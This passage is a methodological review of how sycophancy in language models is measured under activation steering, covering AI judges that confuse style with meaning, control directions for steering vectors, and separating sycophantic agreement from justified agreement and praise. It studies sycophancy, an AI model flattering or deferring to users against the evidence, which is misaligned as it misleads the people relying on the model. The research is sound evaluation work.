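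Whether an edit changes only style depends on the trait being scored. Making a reply more formal shouldn't affect a score for accuracy, but it may well affect a score for warmth. For sycophancy, the answer depends on the definition. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) includes its judge prompt, which describes a sycophantic reply as pleasing the user through "excessive agreement, praise, and validation". Deleting a compliment changes the trait under that definition, but changes only style for a researcher who cares only about deference on facts.

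### How often judges miss a change in meaning

Chen and colleagues tested judges on overclaiming in scientific text, which means claiming more than the evidence supports. In one example, a method "may improve performance in this basin". Some edits widened the scope of the claim, for instance to all basins. Others made it stronger, for instance by saying the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. Control edits changed only the formatting, the formality or the order of the clauses.

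One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them and a third did the judging. Three people then read each pair, without knowing which sentence had been edited, and decided whether one claimed more than the evidence allowed. Of the 288 edits meant to change the claim, 246 did so according to most of the readers. Only 96 of the 190 control edits passed.

The human step was important because relying on the checking model would have left out the changes that models tend to miss. In an earlier version, an edit counted only if that model agreed that it had widened the claim. The model rejected all 12 verified edits that strengthened a claim, each time with a note that acknowledged the change but dismissed it.

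The main experiment tested seven judges in four domains. Each judge gave a graded score, which Chen and colleagues converted into a verdict using a cut-off. Because a judge can become more stable by becoming less sensitive, they compared the judges at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The high S is partly a result of how the cut-offs were chosen, so the more important result is that judges this stable missed about two thirds of the changes in meaning. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56% of the changes, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, to 9%.

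The judges were better at catching edits that made a claim cover more cases than edits that made it sound more certain. They responded to 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier (for example, from "some" to "all"), but to only 21% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may". If the same holds for honesty, a judge could easily miss that a steering vector had made a model overconfident.

But that is an inference, because the experiment tested neither honesty nor sycophancy. A change from "you're right" to "you're wrong" is much more obvious than the loss of a "may", so judges may detect it more often. All seven judges were also small or cheap models, and stronger ones may do better, though steering studies often use small judges too, and GPT-4.1-mini is a common choice. S also doesn't cover length, because Chen and colleagues dropped the edits that lengthened sentences after readers disagreed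 too much about whether the longer versions still made the same claim.

### What agreement with people shows

AI judges agree with people on obvious cases, and agreement with people is the usual defence of using them. The strongest evidence comes from *PERSONA* (2026), in which three experts and GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly 200 replies expressed various personality traits. The model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the experts'. Izawa and colleagues found that people picked the same reply as the judge in 92.8% of comparisons, but each comparison paired a reply the judge had scored above 80 with one it had scored between 10 and 30. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used similar pairs, with one reply scored below 20 and the other above 70.

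This is good evidence that a judge can tell a blatantly sycophantic reply from an ordinary one, but little evidence of how well it scores replies in the middle of the scale, where moderate steering is likely to have its effect.

Agreement is often lower on a wider range of replies:

- *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) sampled 120 replies across different layers and steering strengths. Two people agreed with each other 94.8% of the time, but with the judge only 78.55% of the time.
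- *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) deliberately included unclear cases. The judge recovered 82% of the replies in which people saw the intended trait.
- *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compared ratings of qualities such as clarity and anthropomorphism. AI judges agreed moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.51 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With people, their kappa was 0.01.

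These studies used different tasks and statistics, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. The last result is still a reason for caution about validating one judge against another, because two judges with the same bias will agree. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used this kind of validation in a steering study of 53 traits.

An AI judge can agree with human raters without measuring the same trait. If every sycophantic reply in a test is also effusive, a judge that rates effusiveness will agree with people who are rating deference.

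Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors to identify which of two responses a benchmark's labels favoured, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. In four public sets of paired responses, the predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for random guessing. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. A judge's agreement with labels is informative only to the extent that it exceeds what surface features can achieve. A judge that matched 70% of the MT-Bench votes, for example, would barely have beaten a predictor that doesn't assess whether an answer is right.

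Balancing the lengths doesn't necessarily help. RewardBench, another of the four sets, was designed to keep the preferred response from being the longer one. As a result, always choosing the shorter response gives the right answer for 59.7% of the pairs.

None of this proves that judges rely on surface features. The short strings of characters carry some content, and the predictors did much worse in the two cases where Chen and colleagues could train them on one set and test them on another. People may also prefer longer answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* points out that the human ratings themselves often lack validation. Researchers define criteria such as fluency inconsistently, or not at all, and then treat agreement with the resulting ratings as proof that a judge works.

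### Length, self-description and persuasive writing

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) compared stronger judges with people. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 2,500 replies from 25 models, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. Across models, the judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with words per reply, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings.

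Much of the gap between the judges' correlation with length (0.87) and the humans' (0.44) may come from noise in the human ratings rather than a strong bias toward length in the judges. The reliability of the human verbosity ratings was only 0.31, which limits their correlation with anything else to about √0.31 = 0.56. Correcting for this raises the human correlation to 0.44/0.56, or about 0.79, which isn't far below the judges'. Length is also a sensible cue to verbosity, though it would be a much worse cue to honesty.

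A second result is harder to explain by length. Contreras mainly tested whether models' self-descriptions match their behaviour, and mostly they didn't. But for one of the five traits, responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings and only 0.18 with people's. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't remove the link with the judges. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive because the difference between the two correlations had a p-value of 0.04, uncorrected for multiple tests. If it holds up, a steered model's self-description and an AI judge's score could both indicate a change that people don't see.

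Ji and colleagues provide more direct evidence about style. They had a model write 15 versions of each of 600 research ideas. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding grand claims about the idea's importance, while others removed substance or introduced a logical flaw. Human checkers reviewed a sample of the style rewrites and found that about 93% kept the scientific substance.

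The most informative comparisons pair a sound idea in plain prose with a weak one in persuasive prose. On average, four general-purpose judges scored the sound idea higher only 55.4% of the time. A tie counts as a failure, so a judge that gave every idea the same score would get 0%. Results varied widely between judges. When given no background literature, Qwen3.5-4B favoured the sound idea in 94% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 1%.

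Prompting the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring raised the average only to 57.1%. A separately trained module that described each text's style to the judge raised it to 89.9%. So an AI judge can put substance ahead of style, but researchers can't assume that a given judge does.

### Do the "style modulation heads" show that trait scores follow style?

Izawa and colleagues found that steering just three attention heads in each of two models raised the judge's scores for six traits. These included sycophancy and evil as well as more obviously stylistic traits such as humour and passion. They called these heads "style modulation heads", which might suggest that the trait scores had been measuring style.

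Izawa and colleagues' experiments don't show this, because they never varied style while holding the trait constant, or the reverse. The name rests partly on the finding that switching the heads off sharply lowered trait scores but left coherence and general knowledge steady. That would also happen if the heads carried something broader than style, such as the whole persona that the prompt asked for. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful responses are "not just stylistic artifacts". Using the heads to amplify harmful traits sometimes reduced knowledge and instruction-following more than ordinary steering did.

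They did notice that replies with low coherence often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks, especially for passion, humour and sycophancy. Strong steering toward sycophancy can therefore change a reply's formatting as well as its content, and we can't tell from their scores which change the judge responded to.

### A restyling test

Researchers can answer that question by varying style and content separately. They collect steered and unsteered replies to the same prompts. Another model then rewrites each steered reply in the unsteered model's neutral style, and each unsteered reply in the steered model's style, without changing the content. The judge scores all four versions without being told where they came from.

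Suppose steering lowers a sycophancy score from 70 to 30. The table shows three possible results, with invented numbers.

| Version of the reply | Only content matters | Only style matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Unsteered, in the steered style | 70 | 30 | 55 |
| Steered, in the neutral style | 30 | 70 | 45 |
| Steered | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The change of style accounts for 15 of the 40 points in the last column, and the change of content accounts for the other 25. Real results may not add up so neatly, because a judge might respond to a disagreement only when the model expresses it coldly.

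The test needs two controls. The first is to have the rewriting model paraphrase some replies without changing their style, as Ji and colleagues did, because any rewriting might change the score. The second is to edit some replies so that the content changes and the style stays the same, such as turning a warm reply that endorses a false belief into an equally warm one that corrects it. Without the second control, a judge that gave every reply the same score would pass the test, because style would not affect its scores.

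It is hard to change a sentence's style without changing its content. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad sentences with harmless filler, it kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which make an extra claim. Three revisions of the prompt failed to stop this. Automatically screening out a list of such phrases worked much better. The share of padded sentences that most readers thought had changed the claim fell from 67% to 11%.

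Sycophancy poses the same difficulty. Replacing "I must respectfully disagree" with "That's wrong" makes a reply colder, but it may also make the disagreement stronger. People who don't know which replies came from the steered model should therefore check a sample of the rewrites and judge whether each one endorses the user's belief as strongly as the original reply did.

*APM* (2026), a benchmark for adapting a model's style to its user, suggests a simpler preliminary check. The judge scores how well a reply follows a principle and, separately, how well it avoids the same principle. If both scores are high, the judge is adding noise. Passing this check doesn't rule out a bias toward style, because a judge could consistently treat warm replies as sycophantic and cold ones as honest.

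If the judge's score follows style, the researcher can rewrite the steered and unsteered replies in the same neutral style and compare them again, provided that the judge responds to the content edits. If the score follows content, steering has changed what the model says, but a new habit of answering "no" would also produce that result.

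## Would any disturbance of the same strength have done the same?

Adding almost any vector to a model's activations disturbs its computation, and a disturbed model may agree with users less often whatever the vector represents. Steering experiments therefore need a control direction, which serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial. The researcher applies this vector, which lacks the intended content, in the same way and at the same layer and tokens. If it lowers agreement as much as the sycophancy vector does, the sycophancy vector's content isn't needed to explain the result.

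A good placebo looks and tastes like the drug, but it's less obvious what the equivalent would be for a steering vector. Researchers have to choose both a control direction and how strongly to apply it.

### Which way should it point?

Most studies test this with a vector that has a random direction and the same length (norm) as the steering vector. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered a Gemma model toward explaining things by analogy. The steering vector raised the study's main score to 3.94, while random vectors of equal norm left it at about 3.22. The paper concludes that the effect is "intrinsic to the computed direction".

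Random directions are a weak comparison, though, because they are usually nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given vector is typically only about 1/√d. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, measured a standard deviation of 0.014 for it in Qwen3-14B. A steering vector can have a larger effect than random directions and still do no better than other directions that the model uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found this with a vector meant to make a Qwen model perform a particular task. The vector had a normalized effect of 0.544 and a random direction 0.175, but three non-random comparison directions of the same norm scored between 0.612 and 0.665. In a Llama model, the task vector scored 0.824 and no comparison direction exceeded 0.085.

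Steering along a random direction can change a model's output. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered a model's stories toward social events, and at high strengths their random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 points. A study that compares steering only with no steering would count such a shift as part of the steering vector's effect.

A harder comparison uses random directions from the part of the space where the model's activations vary most, which principal component analysis (PCA) finds. Luo and colleagues drew their "subspace" directions from the top eight principal components.

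The closest thing to a lookalike pill is a vector rebuilt from the same examples with scrambled labels. Let dᵢ be the difference that pair i contributes to a CAA vector. The researcher flips a coin for each pair and reverses the difference if it lands tails:

v_flipped = (1/N) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random.

This sign-flipped vector comes from the same questions, answers and averaging as the original. The only difference is that neither side is consistently labelled as sycophantic.

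A control that destroys too much structure makes the test too easy to pass. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) describes this problem in research on how brain signals follow speech. Shuffling the speech signal from moment to moment removes its slow rhythm. Correlations between the brain signal and the shuffled speech then cluster tightly around zero, which makes real correlations look more significant than they should.

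### Why equal length isn't equal disturbance

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model very differently, because later layers may amplify one and almost ignore the other. Luo and colleagues therefore matched their directions on the disturbance itself. They measured it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities p of the unsteered model and q of the steered model:

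KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log [p(t)/q(t)], summed over all tokens t.

It is zero if steering changes nothing, and it grows as the distributions move apart. The off-target KL, κ (kappa), is the average of this divergence over prompts that have nothing to do with the target behaviour. For a small steering strength α,

κ ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to a small change in each direction. The formula has no linear term in α because the divergence is never negative and equals zero at α = 0, so its slope there is zero.

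Suppose vᵀFv is 0.2 for one vector of length 1 and 0.002 for another. At strength 1, the first has an off-target KL of 0.1 and the second has 0.001, so the second needs ten times the strength to cause the same disturbance. If the second were the control direction in a comparison at equal norm, it would do worse than the first even if its content were just as relevant.

Matching κ also makes the results easier to interpret. Let g be the gradient of the behaviour score, the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest. Steering then changes the score by about α vᵀg. Substituting the strength that gives the chosen κ,

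change in score ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀg / √(vᵀFv).

With κ fixed, only the direction of v matters, because doubling the length of v doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Luo and colleagues set each direction's strength so that κ, measured over 16 tokens, fell between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour score.

Two vectors matched for disturbance are matched only on the prompts used to measure it. If they disturb answers about cooking equally, they might not disturb arguments with users equally. Papers also define "off-target" differently. In *FishBack* (2026), it means the vocabulary words outside the target concept, so the paper's numbers aren't comparable with a KL divergence measured on unrelated prompts.

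### 960 control directions for one sycophancy vector

Luo and colleagues tested a CAA vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B on 128 items. The vector raised the logit difference in favour of the non-sycophantic answer by an average of 4.23. They also tested 320 control directions from each of three families, all with the same off-target KL as the vector.

| Control family | 95th percentile of the effect | Directions that beat the vector | Directions with cosine of at least 0.5 to the vector |
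|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

For each family, the p-value is the number of control directions that do at least as well as the vector, plus one, divided by 321. Luo and colleagues set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, to be applied after correcting for the three tests. The vector passed against random and subspace directions (adjusted p = 0.009). It failed against sign-flipped ones (p = 5/321, or 0.016), though it would have passed at the conventional threshold of 0.05.

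The random directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the vector's. An arbitrary disturbance of this size therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the apparent reduction in sycophancy on this score. The rest depends on direction, since subtracting the vector instead of adding it changed the score by −3.90.

The vector also failed a second test against all three families, which looked at the items where steering did worst. Luo and colleagues ranked the effects on the 128 items and took the seventh smallest, which was −1.5. The p-values imply that 310 of the 320 random directions did at least as well on this measure, as did 139 of the subspace directions and 84 of the sign-flipped ones. A vector with a large average effect can easily do badly on its worst items if its effects vary a lot between items. Luo and colleagues never established how good a vector has to be to pass this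 test, so they treat the result as a failure to show specificity, not as evidence against it.

### Why sign-flipped vectors resemble the original

All four sign-flipped directions that beat the vector pointed largely the same way as it did, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. An extreme case shows how random labels can produce this. Suppose all 128 pairs had exactly the same difference d, and a coin toss for each pair decided whether to keep its sign (heads) or flip it (tails). With 70 heads and 58 tails, the sign-flipped vector is (70 − 58)/128 = 0.094 times d, so it is much shorter than the original but points in the same direction. When the researcher scales it up to match the original's disturbance, it becomes a copy of the original. If more coins had landed tails, it would have become the exact opposite.

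Real differences vary, so the resemblance is only partial. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where u is the direction of the original vector and rms is the root mean square over pairs. A measures how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the average difference. It was 0.61 for this vector, and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more examples doesn't solve the problem. In 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, all from the Qwen series, the standard deviation was never below 0.44.

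Braun found that CAA works best when the differences between pairs agree in direction. But this agreement also raises A, so the better the examples behind a vector, the more its sign-flipped controls will resemble the vector or its opposite.

The p-value of 0.016 is still valid if, without a real link to the label, each pair was equally likely to go either way round. But a quarter of the comparison directions were fairly similar to the vector under test, so failing the test doesn't show that the vector's labels were irrelevant. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines next to the p-value, which requires no more model runs. Another partial remedy is to flip exactly half of the pairs, as they did in a later experiment. In the extreme case above, the 64 positive and 64 negative copies of d would then cancel completely.

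Many rather different directions would pass for an anti-sycophancy vector on this test. Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 directions by their cosine to the anti-sycophancy vector. Those at about 0.3 had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.7 had 91%.

A control direction fitted to scrambled labels can still reveal that an effect is not specific when a random direction does not. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models questions with a hint that named a wrong answer, then asked them to explain their choice, to test whether the explanation drew on the model's representation of the hint. In a small Llama model, removing the hint direction from the activations had a bigger effect than removing a random direction with realistic statistics, but a direction fitted to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. With only the random control, the result would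 have looked specific to the hint. Some of the scrambled directions may have resembled the real one, as in the sycophancy study, and the original effect was only 0.28% as large as the effect of changing the hint itself.

Eftekharizadeh also measured how much each intervention changed the activations. Removing a direction takes out however much of it is present, so directions of equal length don't produce equal edits. In the Llama model, the random-direction edit was about 1.9 times as large as the hint-direction edit. In another model, the one result that passed the test came from hint edits roughly 3 to 12 times larger than the control edits.

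### Can any vector pass, and does the effect carry over?

Failing the test means little if no vector could pass it, so Luo and colleagues ran the full procedure, including the worst-item test, on two other behaviours, with 512 items and 999 directions per family. A vector for continuing English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. A vector can therefore pass the test, at least when it causes a change as large as switching languages. The three passes are fragile, though, since none survived a slight relaxation of the assumption about random signs.

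They also repeated the sycophancy experiment on 1,024 new items in three models. The average logit difference moved the right way by 0.37 in Qwen, but the results didn't replicate in DeepSeek or in Gemma 3 27B, where the difference moved the wrong way. The share of correct answers didn't reliably improve in any model.

Luo and colleagues also tested two models on 64 facts, each in one version where the user was wrong and one where the user was right. They scored each model in two ways. Steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong but worsened three of them when the user was right, which suggests that it made the models oppose users in general. This fits the examples they used to build their vectors, in which the favoured answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes".

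Three people rated the free-text replies, and their ratings didn't match the scores. When users were wrong, steering raised the share of replies with the correct fact by 17.2 percentage points in DeepSeek but only 1.6 in Qwen. When users were right, the share didn't fall in either model. DeepSeek had looked merely contrary on both scores, but in these replies it was correcting errors. Qwen had hardly changed, despite its better scores. The replies were limited to 64 tokens, so it's unclear whether longer conversations would give the same result.

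Luo and colleagues needed an AI judge to compare these replies with those under hundreds of control directions. They used Gemma 3 27B and checked its labels against the human ratings. Its macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over categories, was 0.562, well below the 0.80 they had required. So the free-text results have no reliable comparison with control directions, and any disturbance could in principle have produced part of DeepSeek's 17-point gain.

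### Controls that average zero

Raj's result for CAA looks much cleaner. Raj tested 109 combinations of model, behaviour and steering strength, chosen partly to limit damage to other abilities. On new multiple-choice questions, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. Raj compared each combination with 20 directions from each of three control families. The last column combines Raj's results for the four models.

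| Control family | Average gain | Combinations where CAA beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal norm | 0.001 | 96% |
| Sign-flipped, equal norm | 0.001 | 72.5% |
| Random, equal off-target KL | 0.003 | 84% |

Raj concludes from the averages that the effect is specific to the learned direction, but the averages reveal almost nothing about how often a control direction matches the vector. The effects of sign-flipped directions should average near zero even if many of those directions are near-copies of the vector, because each near-copy tends to have a near-opposite that cancels its effect.

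The last column is more informative, and its results are consistent with SteerCheck's. CAA beat the random directions almost everywhere, but in more than a quarter of the combinations the best sign-flipped directions came close to it or did better. In Llama 3.1, CAA met the threshold against sign-flipped directions in only 53% of combinations. SteerCheck's vector would have met Raj's threshold, since only 4 of 320 sign-flipped directions (1.25%) beat it, but it failed because Luo and colleagues used a stricter one.

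Raj couldn't have met that threshold, because with 20 control directions the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Raj therefore treats the percentages as descriptive. Luo and colleagues' first run, with 100 directions per family, was also too small for their threshold of 0.01.

The studies seem to disagree about random directions, which had a quarter of the vector's effect in SteerCheck and almost none in Raj's results. Raj's scoring may explain part of the difference. Raj steered both toward and away from each behaviour and counted a change as a gain if it went the intended way. If any disturbance made a model 3 points less sycophantic, it would score +3 when the aim was to reduce sycophancy and −3 when the aim was to increase it, for an average of zero. SteerCheck's average covers only steering against sycophancy, so it would still include this drift. Reporting the results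 separately for steering toward and away from a behaviour would show whether this is the reason.

### A vector can pass and still carry the wrong thing

If a vector has a larger effect than well-chosen control directions, its effect depends on its direction as well as its strength. But that direction may not represent the disposition it is named after. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, using a dataset of social behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They built CAA vectors from multiple-choice questions in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. On new questions with the same letter assignments, steering with these vectors moved the answer scores toward the target by 4.63 more than random vectors of equal norm did.

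They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. A vector that carried the idea of "expected" should now favour A. The effect measured by meaning fell to −0.33, but the effect measured by the old letters was still 3.00. Across all five possible reassignments, the effect on the old letters stayed between 3.00 and 4.13, while the effect on the meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. Much of what the vectors carried was a preference for a letter, which no random vector would share.

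On a dataset of moral judgements about actions, however, the CAA vector's effect followed the meaning more than the letter under all five reassignments. A vector can beat random vectors in either case, so Gao and colleagues accept that comparison only as evidence that steering moved the target score.

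## Did the target change while similar behaviours stayed the same?

A steering vector can outperform every control direction and still change more than its target, for instance by making a model reject true claims as well as false ones. To detect this, researchers have to measure the behaviours most easily mistaken for the target. Psychologists call this kind of evidence discriminant validity and have had a standard layout for it since 1959.

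### Three traits, two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked researchers to measure several traits by several methods and to correlate every score with every other. Researchers need several traits to detect when a test measures a neighbouring trait instead of the intended one, and several methods to rule out that two scores agree only because they come from the same kind of test.

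Suppose the traits are sycophantic agreement (accepting a claim the model knows to be false), justified agreement (accepting a true claim) and unearned praise. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for telling them apart. A reply is sycophantic if the user gives a cue, the model shifts toward it, and the shift makes the reply less faithful to truth and evidence. Agreeing with a true claim doesn't normally meet the last condition, and neither does warmth that misleads nobody.

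A researcher tests 50 versions of a chat model, each with different standing instructions. She measures each trait with multiple-choice questions and with an AI judge that scores free-text replies, then correlates the scores across the versions. All the numbers here are invented.

| | False claims, choice | True claims, choice | Praise, choice | False claims, judge | True claims, judge | Praise, judge |
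|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, choice | (0.90) | | | | | |
| True claims, choice | 0.60 | (0.88) | | | | |
| Praise, choice | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.85) | | | |
| False claims, judge | **0.55** | 0.40 | 0.20 | (0.85) | | |
| True claims, judge | 0.38 | **0.50** | 0.15 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Praise, judge | 0.22 | 0.18 | **0.65** | 0.50 | 0.35 | (0.90) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well a measure agrees with itself. The bold numbers are correlations between two measures of the same trait, and Campbell and Fiske's criteria are mostly about them:

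- The bold numbers should be well above zero. They are, which is evidence of convergent validity.
- Each should be higher than the correlations between its two measures and the other method's measures of different traits. For false claims, 0.55 beats 0.40, 0.38, 0.22 and 0.20, and the other two traits also pass.
- Each should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Praise passes, but both kinds of agreement fail, because their multiple-choice scores correlate 0.60 with each other. A habit of choosing "yes" could produce that.
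- The traits should be related in the same way whatever the method. In multiple choice, accepting false claims goes mainly with accepting true ones (0.60, against 0.35 for praise). In the judge's scores it goes mainly with praise (0.50 against 0.45), as it would if the judge mistook warmth for deference.

With these results, the researcher couldn't treat a lower multiple-choice score as a reduction in sycophancy.

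The criteria that compare different traits are also harder to meet in practice. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had language models play 75 public figures and fictional characters. They measured six personality traits by questionnaire, by choices in described situations, and by free-text answers that an AI judge scored. In 99% of 360 tests, two measures of the same trait had a significant positive correlation. That correlation was higher than those between different traits measured by different methods in 79% of tests, and higher than those between different traits measured by the same method in 71%. In 68% of tests, every criterion was met.

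### From correlations to interventions

Correlations like these show whether the measures can tell the traits apart. Whether a steering vector can do so is a separate matter, and it calls for a matrix with a row for each trait the researcher steers and a column for each trait she measures:

T[a, b] = score on b while steering a − score on b without steering.

If the vectors are specific, the largest changes will be on the diagonal, where a and b are the same trait. Changes elsewhere should be near zero unless there is a reason to expect them. Ideally, the researcher should fill in the matrix using two methods, in case a vector mostly carries a letter preference like the one Gao and colleagues found.

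Zeros off the diagonal need careful interpretation. Steering can't lower a model's acceptance rate for false claims if it accepted none before steering, or raise its rate for true claims if it already accepted them all. These limits affect the interpretation of the two main experiments on sycophancy, which reached quite different conclusions.

### Both sides of 25 topics

Buchan presented Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both sides of 25 topics. For example, the user thought the Earth was flat in some conversations and round in others. The topics were six matters of taste (cats or dogs), seven matters of opinion where training might have given the model a preference (remote or office work), six common misconceptions and six well-established facts. The prompt asked the model to play a friend in casual conversation and to answer YES or NO before explaining its view. Buchan sampled 20 replies to each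 statement.

He built the steering vector from a subset of the topics. It was the average activation just before the model disagreed, minus the average just before it agreed, at layer 8. Three hypotheses could explain why such a vector reduces sycophantic agreement:

- It reduces deference to the user, so agreement with correct facts should stay the same.
- It makes the model more likely to say "no" to anything, so both kinds of agreement should fall equally.
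- It works against agreement in general, but some agreement gives way more easily, so both should fall by different amounts.

On seven topics, the unsteered model agreed more than 60% of the time with each of two contradictory statements, which Buchan took as the sign of sycophancy. Steering at strength 2 reduced agreement with these statements by 88.9%, from a baseline of 93.2%, and agreement with correct facts by 14.3%, from a baseline of 95.7%. The two changes differed by 74.6 points with the steering vector and by 7.3 points with random directions, which Buchan tried on some of the items.

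The figures for correct facts look slightly too favourable. Buchan's rates for individual topics average 95.7% only if they exclude the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the model accepted 55% of the time. Over all six facts, steering reduced agreement by 20%. With every statement included, the baselines are still similar, at about 90% for the sycophantic topics and 89% for the facts.

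Buchan concludes that the third hypothesis is right. The results clearly count against the first, since a model that had only stopped deferring would still accept that the Earth is round. They are weaker evidence against a uniform push toward "no", because the model can accept two statements at similar rates with very different confidence. Suppose steering subtracts 5 from the log-odds of a "yes" on every statement. A statement that the model accepted 93% of the time would drop to 8%, but one that it accepted 99.9% of the time would drop only to 87%. Twenty replies are too few to distinguish 99.9% from 97%. The logits of YES and NO would show how far steering had pushed the model's answer to each statement.

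Buchan found that the model's behaviour before steering predicted how much steering would affect each topic. For each topic, he took the lower of the model's agreement rates with the two sides, which is high only if the model agrees with both. This rate's correlation with the drop in agreement was 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. He notes that the rate may reflect how shallow the model's agreement is, which would fit with differences in confidence. Zoos were a conspicuous exception among the new topics. The model usually agreed both that they are unethical and that they are ethical, but steering reduced its agreement by only 24%, when the formula predicted 72%.

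### What one side of a topic hides

Testing only the false versions of the six facts would have made the vector look harmless. The unsteered model accepted those less than 6% of the time, so steering could hardly lower the rate. The damage appeared only on the true versions, which most sycophancy tests leave out.

Testing only one side of a question can also make a preference look like sycophancy. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but only 15.8% of the time that movies are better than books, so it seems to have had a fairly stable preference for books.

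The prompt's framing changed the results a great deal. Buchan used the same vector, at strength 1, to repeat the test on three sycophantic topics and three facts, with a neutral prompt and with one that cast the model as an expert giving an honest assessment.

| Framing | Agreement on sycophantic topics, before and after | Agreement with correct facts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93.3%, 41.1% | 100%, 96.6% |
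| Neutral | 5.0%, 0.0% | 100%, 70.0% |
| Expert | 1.7%, 1.7% | 100%, 93.3% |

With the neutral prompt, the model showed hardly any sycophancy to remove, and the vector mostly made it reject true statements. Testing only in casual conversation would have missed nearly all of this. Buchan suggests that the friendly context keeps the model agreeing with facts as well as encouraging sycophancy. But each percentage for the facts comes from about 30 replies to three statements, so one unusual statement could account for much of the difference between prompts.

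*Playing Devil's Advocate* scored replies differently, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with these. In that study, all 16 of the model's replies still contained the correct fact under CAA. The AI grader credited a reply if the correct fact was visible in it, even if the reply also agreed misleadingly with a false premise. Buchan scored agreement, and in two thirds of cases the reply just opened with YES or NO. A reply that begins "No" and then explains that the Earth is an oblate spheroid would fail Buchan's test but get credit from the AI grader. Luo and colleagues' scores and free-text ratings diverged in a similar way. The vector may therefore damage the model's verdict on a true claim more than the information it gives.

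### Steering agreement and praise separately

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, built separate vectors for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement (the "justified agreement" of the matrix above) and praise. In their main experiment, a user states the answer to a simple question, such as 18 − 12, and is right half the time. They kept only questions the model knew the answer to, meaning that it answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 samples and clearly preferred the correct answer to the alternatives. This rules out cases where the model agrees with a false claim because it doesn't know the answer.

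They measured praise separately by having the model complete a sentence that began "you are" and classifying the completion. They counted all praise as sycophantic because the user was supposedly a mathematics professor asking about elementary arithmetic.

The table gives the average change in the target behaviour, the average of the larger change in the other two behaviours, and the share of layers at which steering was selective. Steering counted as selective at a layer if the target behaviour changed by at least 3 percentage points and by at least three times as much as either of the others. Changes in the other behaviours below one point counted as one point.

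| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in target, points | Largest side effect, points | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
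| | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

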